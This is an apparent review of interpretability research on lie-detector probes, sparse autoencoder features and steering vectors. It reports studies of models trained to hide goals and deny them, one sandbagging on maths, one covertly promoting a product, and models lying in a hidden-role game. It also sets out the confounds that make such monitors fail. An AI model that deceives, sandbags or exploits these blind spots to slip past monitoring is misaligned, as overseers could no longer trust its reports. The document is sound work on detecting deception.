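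With role-play, researchers can study more natural text in which the expected answer differs from the true one. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant.

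In this raw form, the system prompt reveals whether an answer is a lie, because every lie follows a persona prompt and every honest answer follows the ordinary assistant prompt. A second version puts both the lie and the honest answer after the same persona prompt. For example, the conspiracy theorist says in one transcript that the Moon landing was staged and in another that it was real.

Three further tests each set truth against one suspected confound:

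- **Likelihood.** A scoring rule rewards wrong answers, and the conversation is full of them, so the model finds the wrong answer more probable.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that a character called Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree with her.
- **Compliance.** The model must answer in square brackets. The right answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]". Other examples reverse the brackets.

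The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for eight earlier probes, named as in the paper, and for a version of one of them adapted to chat ("Marks/Bürger Lie"). An AUROC above 0.5 means the probe tends to rank true answers as more truthful than false ones.

| Probe | Training contrast | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
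| Marks/Bürger Truth | true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | the same, as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Zou RepE | instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | characters who lie or tell the truth | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
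| Cooney DYL | replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Cundy DolusChat | replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| MacDiarmid CP | "yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Goldowsky-Dill SD | "Yes" or "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

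The probes closest to answer-word detectors are MacDiarmid CP and Goldowsky-Dill SD. Each comes from a single question, by subtracting the activation at one answer word from the activation at the other. They were the worst of the group on the original responses. (The developers of the second had reversed its direction because it worked better that way in their tests, which helps explain why it often disagrees with the others.)

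Compliance was the most damaging confound. Every earlier probe except Goldowsky-Dill SD scored below 0.5, most far below, so these probes generally rated a false answer in the requested brackets as more truthful than a true answer in other brackets. In ordinary training data, honest answers are usually also the answers the model should give, so a probe trained on that data may learn to detect compliance instead of truth.

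The drop from separate prompts to a shared one depends on which answer the prompt favours, not only on the oddness of giving a persona text that someone else wrote. The researchers tested this by placing both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the lie is the answer that doesn't fit. Most of the earlier probes did better there than under the persona prompt, and Cooney DYL rose from 0.33 to 0.99.

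The new probe's training data add examples to the Marks/Bürger data in which a system prompt instructs the model to always give the same answer. For example, the model is told to always answer "No" and is asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both "Yes" and "No" as replies, labeled true or false according to the facts. In these examples, the true reply disobeys the instruction and is the less probable one, and "Yes" is true in some examples and false in others.

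The probe's perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, since its training data were designed to remove those confounds. The persona results are better evidence, because its training data contained no personas. The probe also did fairly well on personas in two Gemma models, where its average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.99. Fictional worlds were the hardest. For a wizard from the Harry Potter books under the shared prompt, it scored only 0.69 on Gemma 3 27B.

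Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney DYL scored almost perfectly on all three special tests but only 0.17 when both answers followed the persona prompt, so something other than the three suspected confounds must have caused the low score.

### When the same "Yes" is true and false

A stronger test keeps the wording identical and changes only whether the statement is true. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) did this with models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two of these models can deny the same goal in the same words when only one of them has it, so a classifier that sees only the text must give both denials the same score. With the models' written reasoning removed, a probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

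The probe's training data, called FIBS, contain 163,016 transcripts. In nearly all of them, a reader can tell from the conversation whether a statement is honest or false. In about three quarters, a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" follows a truthful or deceptive answer, and the data include both true and false replies to it. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a dishonest one, so the word alone does not help predict the label.

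For the hidden goals, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" after the denial and supplied the answer themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No." They then compared the probe's falsehood scores:

contrast = score with "Yes." − score with "No."

If the denial was a lie, a good probe might give 0.9 to "Yes.", which is then false, and 0.2 to "No.", for a contrast of 0.7. If the denial was honest, the scores might be 0.1 and 0.8, for a contrast of −0.7. A detector for the word "Yes" would give the same contrast in both cases, so it would do no better than chance.

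Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on eight models with hidden goals, comparing each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The probe's AUROC for separating the two was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. Nothing in the text shows which denials are false, so the probe must be using information from inside the model. This rules out the wording of the denial as an explanation more firmly than any of the persona tests do.

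That information needn't be a representation of truth. Training leaves traces in a model's activations, and a probe could use those to tell two models apart. Comparing denials within one model removes this explanation but introduces another. The model has seen much more about its own goal in training, so the probe may be detecting a familiar topic. One of the eight models offers a partial check. It had learned to promote a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and to behave normally with free users. A probe that detected familiar topics should flag its denials to both groups. The probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials to enterprise customers, at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but flagged only 2 per cent of the denials to free users.

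The probe could still be responding to an answer word, the one the model would have given. Hollinsworth and colleagues also measured how much more probability the model assigned to "No" than to "Yes" as a reply to "Did you respond truthfully?" This score had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, slightly above the probe's 0.908. The probe may therefore be detecting a mismatch between the "Yes." that the researchers supplied and the "No" that the model was more likely to produce. Using random letters for the two answers, as in the ally-and-rival game, would help to separate the model's tendency to answer "No" from a judgment about the denial.

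In another experiment, a hint led models to change an answer they had given consistently without it. The probe and the token score were both nearly perfect on Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters. On three other models, including the smallest Qwen, the probe did better than the token score, so at least on those models it used more information than the model's preference between two words.

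The selection of examples probably made the hidden-goal test easier, because the researchers kept only the lies that a monitor had recognised from the model's written reasoning and the honest denials that it hadn't flagged. The labels are also uncertain, because training a model to act on a goal doesn't guarantee that it represents itself as having one. The model with an AUROC of 0.63 had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose. When the conversation included an example of it doing so, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as a sign that, without the example, the model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal, so its denial may not have been a lie.

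## Do sparse autoencoder features named after a concept detect it?

To train a probe, a researcher chooses a label and then looks for a direction that predicts it. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds thousands of directions without labels, and people or language models name them afterwards. Training without labels avoids confounds in labelled data, but the names mostly come from words.

### How a feature gets its name

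An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a few active parts, called features. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write it in two steps:

z = σ(h · W_enc + b_enc)

rebuilt h = z · W_dec + b_dec

Here *h* is the activation at one position, *z* lists the strength of every feature, and σ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. Each feature has one direction in W_enc, which determines when it becomes active, and another in W_dec, which it adds to the rebuilt activation. A typical SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 features per layer, for activations of 2,304 numbers. In the classic version, training minimises

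‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ · (sum of the feature strengths)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Some SAEs drop this penalty and keep only the K strongest features. Either way, training favors features that help rebuild activations with only a few active at once, whether or not they correspond to concepts.

The usual way to name a feature is to collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what they have in common. The alternative is to apply the unembedding matrix to the feature's direction in W_dec, as the logit lens does with an activation, and see which tokens the feature promotes. In Gemma 2 9B, Liu and Deng found a feature that one might call "cold" because it promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

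A feature named from example texts can easily be given a concept's name when it detects only a word. Suppose a feature responds only to the token "wait". If the texts include many worked solutions, its strongest examples may all be passages in which the writer spots a mistake and starts again, and the language model naming the feature may reasonably label it "reconsidering an approach". "Please wait by the entrance" would also activate the feature, but it isn't among the examples.

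Naming a feature from the tokens it promotes has a similar problem, because the list always consists of words. One of Liu and Deng's features promotes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust" together. Another promotes "ex", "EX", "exh" and "EXC", which are spelled similarly but don't share a meaning. Both features passed Liu and Deng's test for semantic features, which requires the top ten tokens to be similar in spelling and in the model's embeddings, and a few tokens to stand out from the rest. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed, though that share depends on the thresholds they chose.

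The features that passed push the model towards particular words. When Liu and Deng removed one of these features as the model processed the text that activated it most, the score of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features that failed the test. But the tokens a feature promotes can be a poor guide to what activates it. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in the early layers mostly recognise input tokens and promote no particular tokens, while many features in the late layers promote specific output tokens.

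### Adding three words to an ordinary text

Several research groups have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing SAE activations on written reasoning with activations on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features deserve the name. They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

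- It is active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It stays quiet on ordinary text that merely contains typical phrases, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- It responds about equally when someone rewords the text and leaves the reasoning intact.

They found candidates in the usual way. For each feature, they took the highest activation in each 64-token excerpt and compared reasoning text with general web text:

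d = (average on reasoning text − average on web text) / pooled standard deviation

The reasoning text was either worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or answers to general questions with the reasoning written out. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the researchers kept the 100 features with the largest *d*. The average *d* in these sets ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 in the main experiments, so the features separated the two kinds of text. But worked solutions also differ from web pages in vocabulary and style, so this comparison can't show whether the features respond to reasoning or to those other differences.

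To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each candidate most and inserted a few of them into web text, usually three per 64-token excerpt. They computed *d* again between 500 altered and 500 unaltered excerpts and classified each feature by the size of the effect. The table gives the number of features in each class for some of the combinations that used mathematics solutions.

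| Model and layer | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

In the 14 main combinations, between 45 and 90 per cent of candidates showed at least a small effect. In eight more, which covered other models and other ways of choosing candidates, the range was 43 to 96 per cent.

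These totals somewhat overstate the support for the word explanation. Ma and colleagues tried eight ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by the one that worked best, which will lift some features above the threshold for a small effect. Large effects are more convincing evidence. About 44 per cent of the candidates in the main combinations showed them, but no more than 8 per cent did in the two Gemma 2 models.

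For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, putting the tokens at the front of the text had the largest effect for 70 per cent of the features, so most of them didn't need the words to appear in a suitable sentence. The median activation was 26 on web text, 69 after the insertion and 144 on reasoning text. The averages were 417, 550 and 558, but a minority of very high activations accounts for much of the near match between the last two.

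### Counterexamples for the remaining features

A feature that ignores inserted tokens might still follow a longer pattern of phrasing. Ma and colleagues therefore took up to 20 of the remaining features from each combination and had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, try to refute the label:

1. Gemini looked at the feature's strongest tokens and texts and guessed what pattern it follows.
2. It wrote texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning. Such a text counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation on reasoning text.
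3. It paraphrased the feature's strongest reasoning texts so as to avoid the pattern. A paraphrase counted against the feature if the activation fell below 5 per cent of that maximum.
4. It repeated this for up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind.

The last step used Gemini to classify each feature as a genuine reasoning feature or not. None of the 248 features from the main combinations passed, nor did any of the 117 from three other models.

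One feature in Gemma 3 4B responded strongly to passages that split a multiplication or a time calculation into steps. It also responded to passages about someone packing china or ironing shirts, as long as they said the items were handled "separately" or "individually". It did not respond when Gemini reworded the time calculation without such words. "Doing things one at a time" would describe the feature better than "reasoning".

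Some of the counterexamples are less persuasive. A packing plan that puts the steps in order arguably involves a little reasoning. One of the paraphrases just lists uses of machine learning in healthcare. If the original text included reasoning about which uses to mention, the paraphrase dropped it, and a real reasoning detector shouldn't activate on the paraphrase either. The test is also strict, since Gemini had up to 50 attempts to find three failures of each kind. Ma and colleagues didn't run the procedure on a feature already known to detect its concept, so we don't know whether any feature could pass. The examples do show that a phrasing pattern often predicts these features' activations better than the presence of reasoning does.

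The definition also requires a single feature to track reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model could spread the relevant information over many features, or that one feature could respond both to a typical phrase and to the reasoning that goes with it. None of these features would count as genuine reasoning features, although they might help detect reasoning.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours a stable cue

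Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this result. They treat an activation during reasoning as the sum of two parts:

h = a·v + b·g

The direction *v* stands for a cue such as the word "wait" and is the same in every reasoning text. The vector *g* stands for everything that varies between reasoning texts. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and is spread evenly over *m* directions at right angles to *v*. The SAE has one feature for *v* and one for each of the *m* directions, so without a penalty it could reconstruct *h* perfectly.

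With the penalty, the best solution reduces the strength of every feature by λ/2, or to zero if it was smaller than that. If a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cutoff is 0.2 and the cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.8. If *g* is spread over 100 directions, its typical strength along each is only 0.1, so most of these features are set to zero and the SAE keeps about 1 per cent of the squared length of *g*. With four directions, the typical strength is 0.5 and the SAE keeps about half of the squared length.

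The theorem gives a general limit:

share of *g* that the SAE keeps ≤ √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / 2b

Since *u* grows with the square root of *m*, the share falls exponentially as the content spreads over more directions. Similarly, an SAE that keeps the K strongest features preserves the cue if it is among them, but preserves at most a share of *g* on the order of K·log(m)/m.

So an SAE can lose most of the content of some reasoning and still represent the word "wait" almost perfectly. However, the theoretical model assumes much of what it is meant to explain. It defines the reasoning part as averaging to zero and having no common direction across texts, so no single feature could detect it even without a penalty. If reasoning also produced a constant component in the activation, the penalty would suppress that component as little as it suppresses the cue. The theorem is therefore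 about stable and variable content, not about words and concepts as such. It also takes the SAE's directions as given, whereas a real SAE learns them and could devote a feature to any combination that occurs often. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, which seems appropriate.

### How common are single-word features?

Estimates of how many SAE features follow single words vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, use a strict definition. One whole word, including its close variants, must account for at least 12 of the feature's 20 strongest activations, and the strongest activation must be well above the next. In GPT-2 small, 364 of 294,912 features (about 0.12 per cent) met both conditions, and 91 per cent of those were in the first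 layer. The paper gives 1.48 per cent because it divides the count for all twelve layers by the number of features in one. Including features that follow fragments of words raises the total to 4,227, or 1.4 per cent of all features.

Cho and colleagues also checked the automatic labels of these features and found that 64 per cent contained the word itself. Some of the others may describe the word in different terms, but a reader who saw only the label might not realise that the feature follows a single word.

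Cho and colleagues tested whether such features matter to the model by deleting them one at a time. For this test, they chose features whose direction in W_dec lies close to the input vector of one token. In 178 of 208 layers, counted over seven combinations of model and SAE, deleting one of these features lowered that token's score more than deleting a comparable random feature did. The selection partly explains this, since removing a direction that resembles a token tends to lower the token's score. But the effect also held in eight of nine settings when the comparison features were equally close to some token's vector.

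Deleting a feature usually had a small effect. For ordinary nouns, it lowered the noun's score by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.52 for numbers and digits. The effect also depended on who had trained the SAE. With the LlamaScope collection, the token stayed within twice its previous rank after 96 to 98 per cent of deletions, which suggests that other features carried the same information. With GemmaScope on the Gemma 2 models, it did so after 62 to 71 per cent of deletions.

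*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) studied the same GPT-2 SAEs and estimated that 35 to 45 per cent of the features mainly rebuild common single tokens. In layer 8, 76 per cent of the features could be activated by a single token with no other text. This is compatible with the much lower count, because a feature that a lone token can activate may also respond to other tokens or to longer passages. The looser count is probably more relevant for anyone relying on labels. A feature that responds to "lie", "lied" and "liar" fails the strict definition if no single word dominates, but it could easily be labelled "deception".

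### Changing how the SAE learns

Dooms and Wilhelm trace the problem to the training data. Even in later layers, an activation depends heavily on the current token and the one or two before it. Some short token sequences are more than a million times as common as others. An SAE can therefore greatly lower its average error by learning to reconstruct the most common tokens, which uses up many of its features.

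Their remedy is a lookup table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary:

rebuilt h = z · W_dec + b_dec + lookup(current token)

Each entry in the table starts as the activation its token produces by itself. The table supplies this part, so the features only have to account for what the context adds. In GPT-2 small, these SAEs matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with about 25 per cent fewer active features. Fewer than 5 per cent of their features responded strongly to any single token.

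Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 features by hand for complexity, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. For one common type of SAE, the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 with the table, though the sample was very small. The table uses only the current token, so a feature that responds to a pair of words, or to a habit of phrasing such as "First, I need to", could remain unchanged.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train SAEs for Qwen3.5-9B on the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens, rather than on individual tokens. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs that average. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, on the theory that neighbouring passages share a subject more often than they share exact words.

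To see how many features stand for concepts, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 at random from each SAE and showed a language model ten texts that strongly activated each one. A feature passed if a single concept explained at least six of the texts and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain them. In Mean-Chunk, 348 features passed, about twice the 172 in an ordinary SAE trained on the same text, but about two thirds still failed. Like automatic labels, this count relies only on strongly activating texts, and nobody tried to write counterexamples for the 348 features that passed.

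Wang and colleagues did use counterexamples in a separate test. For each of five kinds of reasoning, such as planning and backtracking (giving up one approach for another), they picked the best feature in each SAE. They then had a language model write some passages with the reasoning but not its usual cue words, and others with the cue words but not the reasoning. When the cue words were missing, the Mean-Chunk SAE's feature detected 66 per cent of the backtracking passages, while the features from two token-level SAEs detected less than 5 per cent.

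The comparison favours the chunk method because the cue words included the ones that had activated the token-level features. The low scores are still informative, because a backtracking feature that fails when those words are removed is a poor detector of backtracking.

The combined scores are less impressive. Wang and colleagues average the share of passages detected without cue words and the share of cue-only passages correctly ignored, so a detector that never responds would score 50 per cent. Across the five kinds of reasoning, an ordinary SAE scored 46.6 per cent, and a variant that encourages neighbouring tokens to share features scored 25.9. Most versions of the SAEs that combine the two chunk methods scored between 59 and 64 per cent, which is better than the alternatives but far from reliable. Averaging over hundreds of tokens may also hide something brief, such as one false sentence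 in a long answer.

### Deception features during a lie

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the situation of someone monitoring a model for dishonesty. It used a party game about politics in which the model secretly plays the Fascist Leader and wins if the other players elect it president. In the sixth round, they ask it outright whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. All 38 models lied at least once.

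The researchers then used Gemma 2 and the GemmaScope collection to check whether SAE features labelled for deception were active during the lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the examples. Only one feature in the group, "secrecy in interactions", responded reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-related features up or down didn't stop the lying.

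DeLeeuw and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they ran only 2 to 30 games per model. The labels suggest an explanation. "Misinformation in news contexts" probably describes passages *about* misinformation, since a language model would have produced the label by summarising such passages. A model that tells the other players "I am a Liberal" isn't writing about deception, so a feature for that topic could be accurate and still not activate. The model was also under instructions to win ruthlessly, and it may not represent a bluff in a game as deception at all.

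In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and compared the SAE activations for responses that made the trade with those for refusals. The two groups formed separate clusters, which DeLeeuw and colleagues take as a sign that the SAE captures ethical decision-making. But the features that differed most had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns". A response that places a trade would contain quantities and trading commands that a refusal wouldn't, so the clusters may reflect what the responses look like.

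### Labels, selection or dictionary?

When a feature labeled "deception" or "reasoning" fails to detect that concept, the problem could be the label, the choice of feature, or the SAE's whole set of features, often called its dictionary.

A bad label is the easiest problem to correct. Ma and colleagues' counterexamples usually suggest a more accurate label, such as "first-person planning phrases", and the feature may detect those phrases well. Correcting the label prevents a false conclusion, but it doesn't provide a feature that detects reasoning.

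There is good evidence that the way features are selected is also part of the problem. A feature for reasoning in general should appear among the top candidates for any reasoning dataset. For the Gemma 3 models, however, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features that Ma and colleagues selected with mathematics solutions were also among the 100 they selected with general questions. Comparing each dataset with web text seems to select mostly features that are typical of that dataset. The dictionary could contain a better feature that ranked below the ones that follow the dataset's style.

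Better selection may not be enough, though. When Wang and colleagues chose their backtracking features, some of the passages they used lacked the usual cue words, which should have put a pure word detector at a disadvantage. The token-level SAEs still produced features that depended on the cues, while a dictionary trained on chunks of the same text contained one that mostly didn't. For backtracking in this one model, the dictionary is therefore a more likely cause than the selection method. This doesn't mean that the model lacks a representation of backtracking, since both dictionaries came from the same layer of the same model.

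## Does steering with a word's direction change behaviour or only wording?

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. If adding an "honesty" direction makes a model more honest, for example by making it admit something it would otherwise have hidden, that seems like better evidence that the direction is named correctly than any detector score. But steering may only make the model write "honest" more often while it misleads the user as before, or change the reply so slightly that the change shows up only in an internal readout.

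### How an answer letter gets into the vector

Most steering vectors come from contrasting pairs. In a common recipe, contrastive activation addition, each item is a question with two options, such as (A) agreeing with a user's mistake and (B) correcting it. The researcher appends one answer, records the activation at the answer token, does the same for the other answer, and averages the differences over many items:

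v = average of (activation at the answer that shows the behaviour − activation at the other answer)

steered activation = h + λ·v

Here λ sets the strength, and a negative λ steers away from the behaviour.

The activations come from tokens such as "A" and "Yes", so the vector can pick up the difference between the letters. Suppose each activation is roughly a behaviour part plus a letter part, and the answer that shows the behaviour is "A" in a share *p* of the items. Then

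v ≈ behaviour difference + (2p − 1) · (part for "A" − part for "B")

If *p* is 0.6, a fifth of the letter difference stays in the vector. If *p* is 0.5, it cancels.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made the desired answer "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No", but still found a bias. They built vectors for 40 datasets, mostly about personality and AI risk, and tested them on chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they measured how quickly the score of the desired answer rose relative to the other answer as the steering strength λ increased. Steering generally worked better when the desired answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". Neither letter had an advantage overall, but some datasets favoured one, with the vector for accepting correction steering better towards "B" and the vector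 for self-awareness towards "A". In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

The bias and the reversals could have the same cause. Suppose a vector adds 1 point to the desired answer's lead and, whatever the question, 2 points to "A" relative to "B". The desired answer's lead then rises by 3 points when that answer is "A" and falls by 1 when it is "B". The average over the two cases is still +1, so the vector appears to work. A vector can favour "A" even after balancing, because the behaviour direction may overlap with the direction for "A". Tan and colleagues found that the letter or word explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

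Later work confirmed that steering is unreliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of prompting for the activations on 36 similar datasets. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent by dataset. It was more reliable when the activation differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. Braun's longer thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), concludes that one straight direction is often too simple an approximation of a behaviour.

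Results also vary between models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors, which carry a task such as giving antonyms, on models from many families. With the original settings, only 20 per cent of model and task combinations reached at least 90 per cent of the accuracy that five examples in the prompt would give. An extensive search for better settings raised that share to 52 per cent. Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, a method that compares logit lens readouts from early and final layers to favour factual answers. It helped the original Llama considerably but most other models little or not at all. Correct and incorrect answers tended to become probable at the same layer, so comparing layers did little to distinguish them.

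Another problem is that choosing an answer letter is different from showing the behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) took steering that worked on multiple-choice questions and applied it to free-form replies, which a judge scored for the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
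| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy rose and fell as the researchers intended. Hallucination rose whichever way they steered. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often makes the text incoherent and that a judge may score the nonsense as hallucination, which may explain the rise.

### More of the word without more of the concept

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, has a language model give each reply three separate scores from 0 to 2. They cover whether the reply includes the target concept, whether it follows the user's instruction and whether it is fluent. The fluency score is there because a steered model can otherwise "cheat" by producing fragments related to the concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives the formula that combines the three:

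overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. The judge seems about as dependable as a human rater. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.58 between the judge and human raters, compared with 0.57 among the human raters.

But none of the three scores measures behaviour. *Steerable by Design* (2026) spells out a version of the rubric in which the concept score is 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if the reply mentions it and 2 if the reply clearly incorporates it. A fluent, relevant reply that praises honesty and contains a lie could get full marks. A high score for an "honesty" vector therefore shows only that the model writes about honesty.

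Steering can even produce the word without the concept. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) made a very simple word direction by subtracting the input vector for "treasury" from the input vector for "bank". They added it in a middle layer as Llama 3.1 8B continued "The government moved public reserves to the". Without steering, the model wrote "treasury for safekeeping". With steering, it wrote "bank of the river, away from the rising flood", which uses "bank" in the wrong sense.

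Their main method uses word-guessing clues instead. The model has to guess "bank" from "money, finance, teller, account" and "treasury" from "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The steering vector is the average difference between its activations just before the two guesses. With this vector, the same sentence ended in "bank for safekeeping". Over 15 target words, a judge gave the clue vectors 1.28 out of 2 and the input vectors 0.43 for bringing out the target in sentences that already suited it. But the input vectors were at a disadvantage, because the model may represent words differently in its middle layers than at the input. A Jacobian lens direction, which corrects for a similar mismatch on the way to the output, would be a fairer test of steering with a single word.

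### A readout moves and the text hardly does

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, studied vectors for mathematical concepts. Each vector was the average activation on texts about one concept, such as groups or metric spaces, minus the average over all concepts. Gangloff added these vectors to 7- and 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek models as they answered questions such as how many seconds are in a week.

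To measure the effect, Gangloff fed each finished reply back into the model without steering and projected its average activation onto the concept vector. This matters because a readout taken during steering could simply detect the added vector. At an intensity of 0.3, where the added vector is 30 per cent as long as a typical activation, the readout moved in the intended direction for 48 of 53 concepts in the larger model and 36 of 53 in the smaller one. But in the smaller model's replies, the concept's name appeared at most once in 10,000 words, with or without steering.

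In a second test, the text was about one concept and Gangloff steered with the vector for a broader concept that includes it, as "group" includes "abelian group". For comparison, Gangloff took an unsteered text and added one sentence about the broader concept without naming it. This raised the readout by 0.15 standard deviations, and a judge noticed that the text was now more about that concept. Steering could raise the readout by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge noticed no difference. So steering changed the text enough to affect the model's activations, but not in a way the judge recognised as more of the concept.

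In the same test, adding the broader concept's vector in the smaller model made the text name the concept somewhat more often, from 0.51 to as much as 0.73 times per 100 words, but the judge didn't find the text more about the concept.

Gangloff's explanation is that the direction that detects a concept can differ from the one that makes the model write its name. The latter, which Gangloff calls the writing vector, comes from the Jacobian lens. The cosine similarity between the two was typically only 0.01 to 0.02 for mathematical concepts. Adding a concept vector of length α moves the activation along the writing vector by

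α × cosine similarity

With a similarity of 0.02, a concept vector would have to be 50 times as long as the writing vector to push the name equally hard, and the text becomes incoherent well before that length. For emotions, the average similarity was 0.06 in one model and 0.09 in the other, so the vector would have to be only 11 to 18 times as long. Gangloff also ranked all tokens by how much steering the larger model raised their probability. Steering with an emotion's vector put the emotion's name at a median rank of 20 to 40, while the names of technical mathematical concepts ranked between 16,000th and 29,000th.

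The mathematical vectors may also be poor representations of their concepts. Simple word statistics separated texts about different concepts better than the vectors did (AUROC 0.98 versus 0.72 to 0.79). Texts about S₃, the group of ways to rearrange three objects, scored higher on the vector for "abelian group" than texts about the integers did, although the integers form an abelian group and S₃ doesn't. The vectors seem to follow how closely topics are related. A probe on the same models identified which objects belong to which structure, so the models had information that the vectors lacked.

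### When does a direction reach the output?

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that the logit lens's accuracy predicts whether steering will make a model write a particular word. This accuracy is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the right answer first at a given layer. In five models, across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, peak accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. For example, steering Gemma 2 2B towards "Paris" at layer 22 made it write that Big Ben is in the heart of Paris. The same procedure had no effect at layer 13, where the lens never ranked the right answer first.

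The reason is that the model's final step is roughly linear, so adding a direction *d* changes the token scores by approximately

W · norm(d)

where *W* is the unembedding matrix. Steering raises "Paris" if this gives "Paris" a high score. An accurate probe doesn't guarantee that. In Billa's experiments, a trained probe could separate the answers with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, but steering did nothing at the early ones.

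One exception to the rule is odd and even numbers, where the lens was right 27 per cent of the time but steering failed because the direction ranked "odd" only 13,440th. Concepts that the lens can hardly read also inflate the correlation, since steering has almost no effect on them. Without those concepts, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models, though still at least 0.84 in three others. Billa also measured success by the probability of a single token, which alignment with the vocabulary is bound to raise, whether or not it helps to change behaviour.

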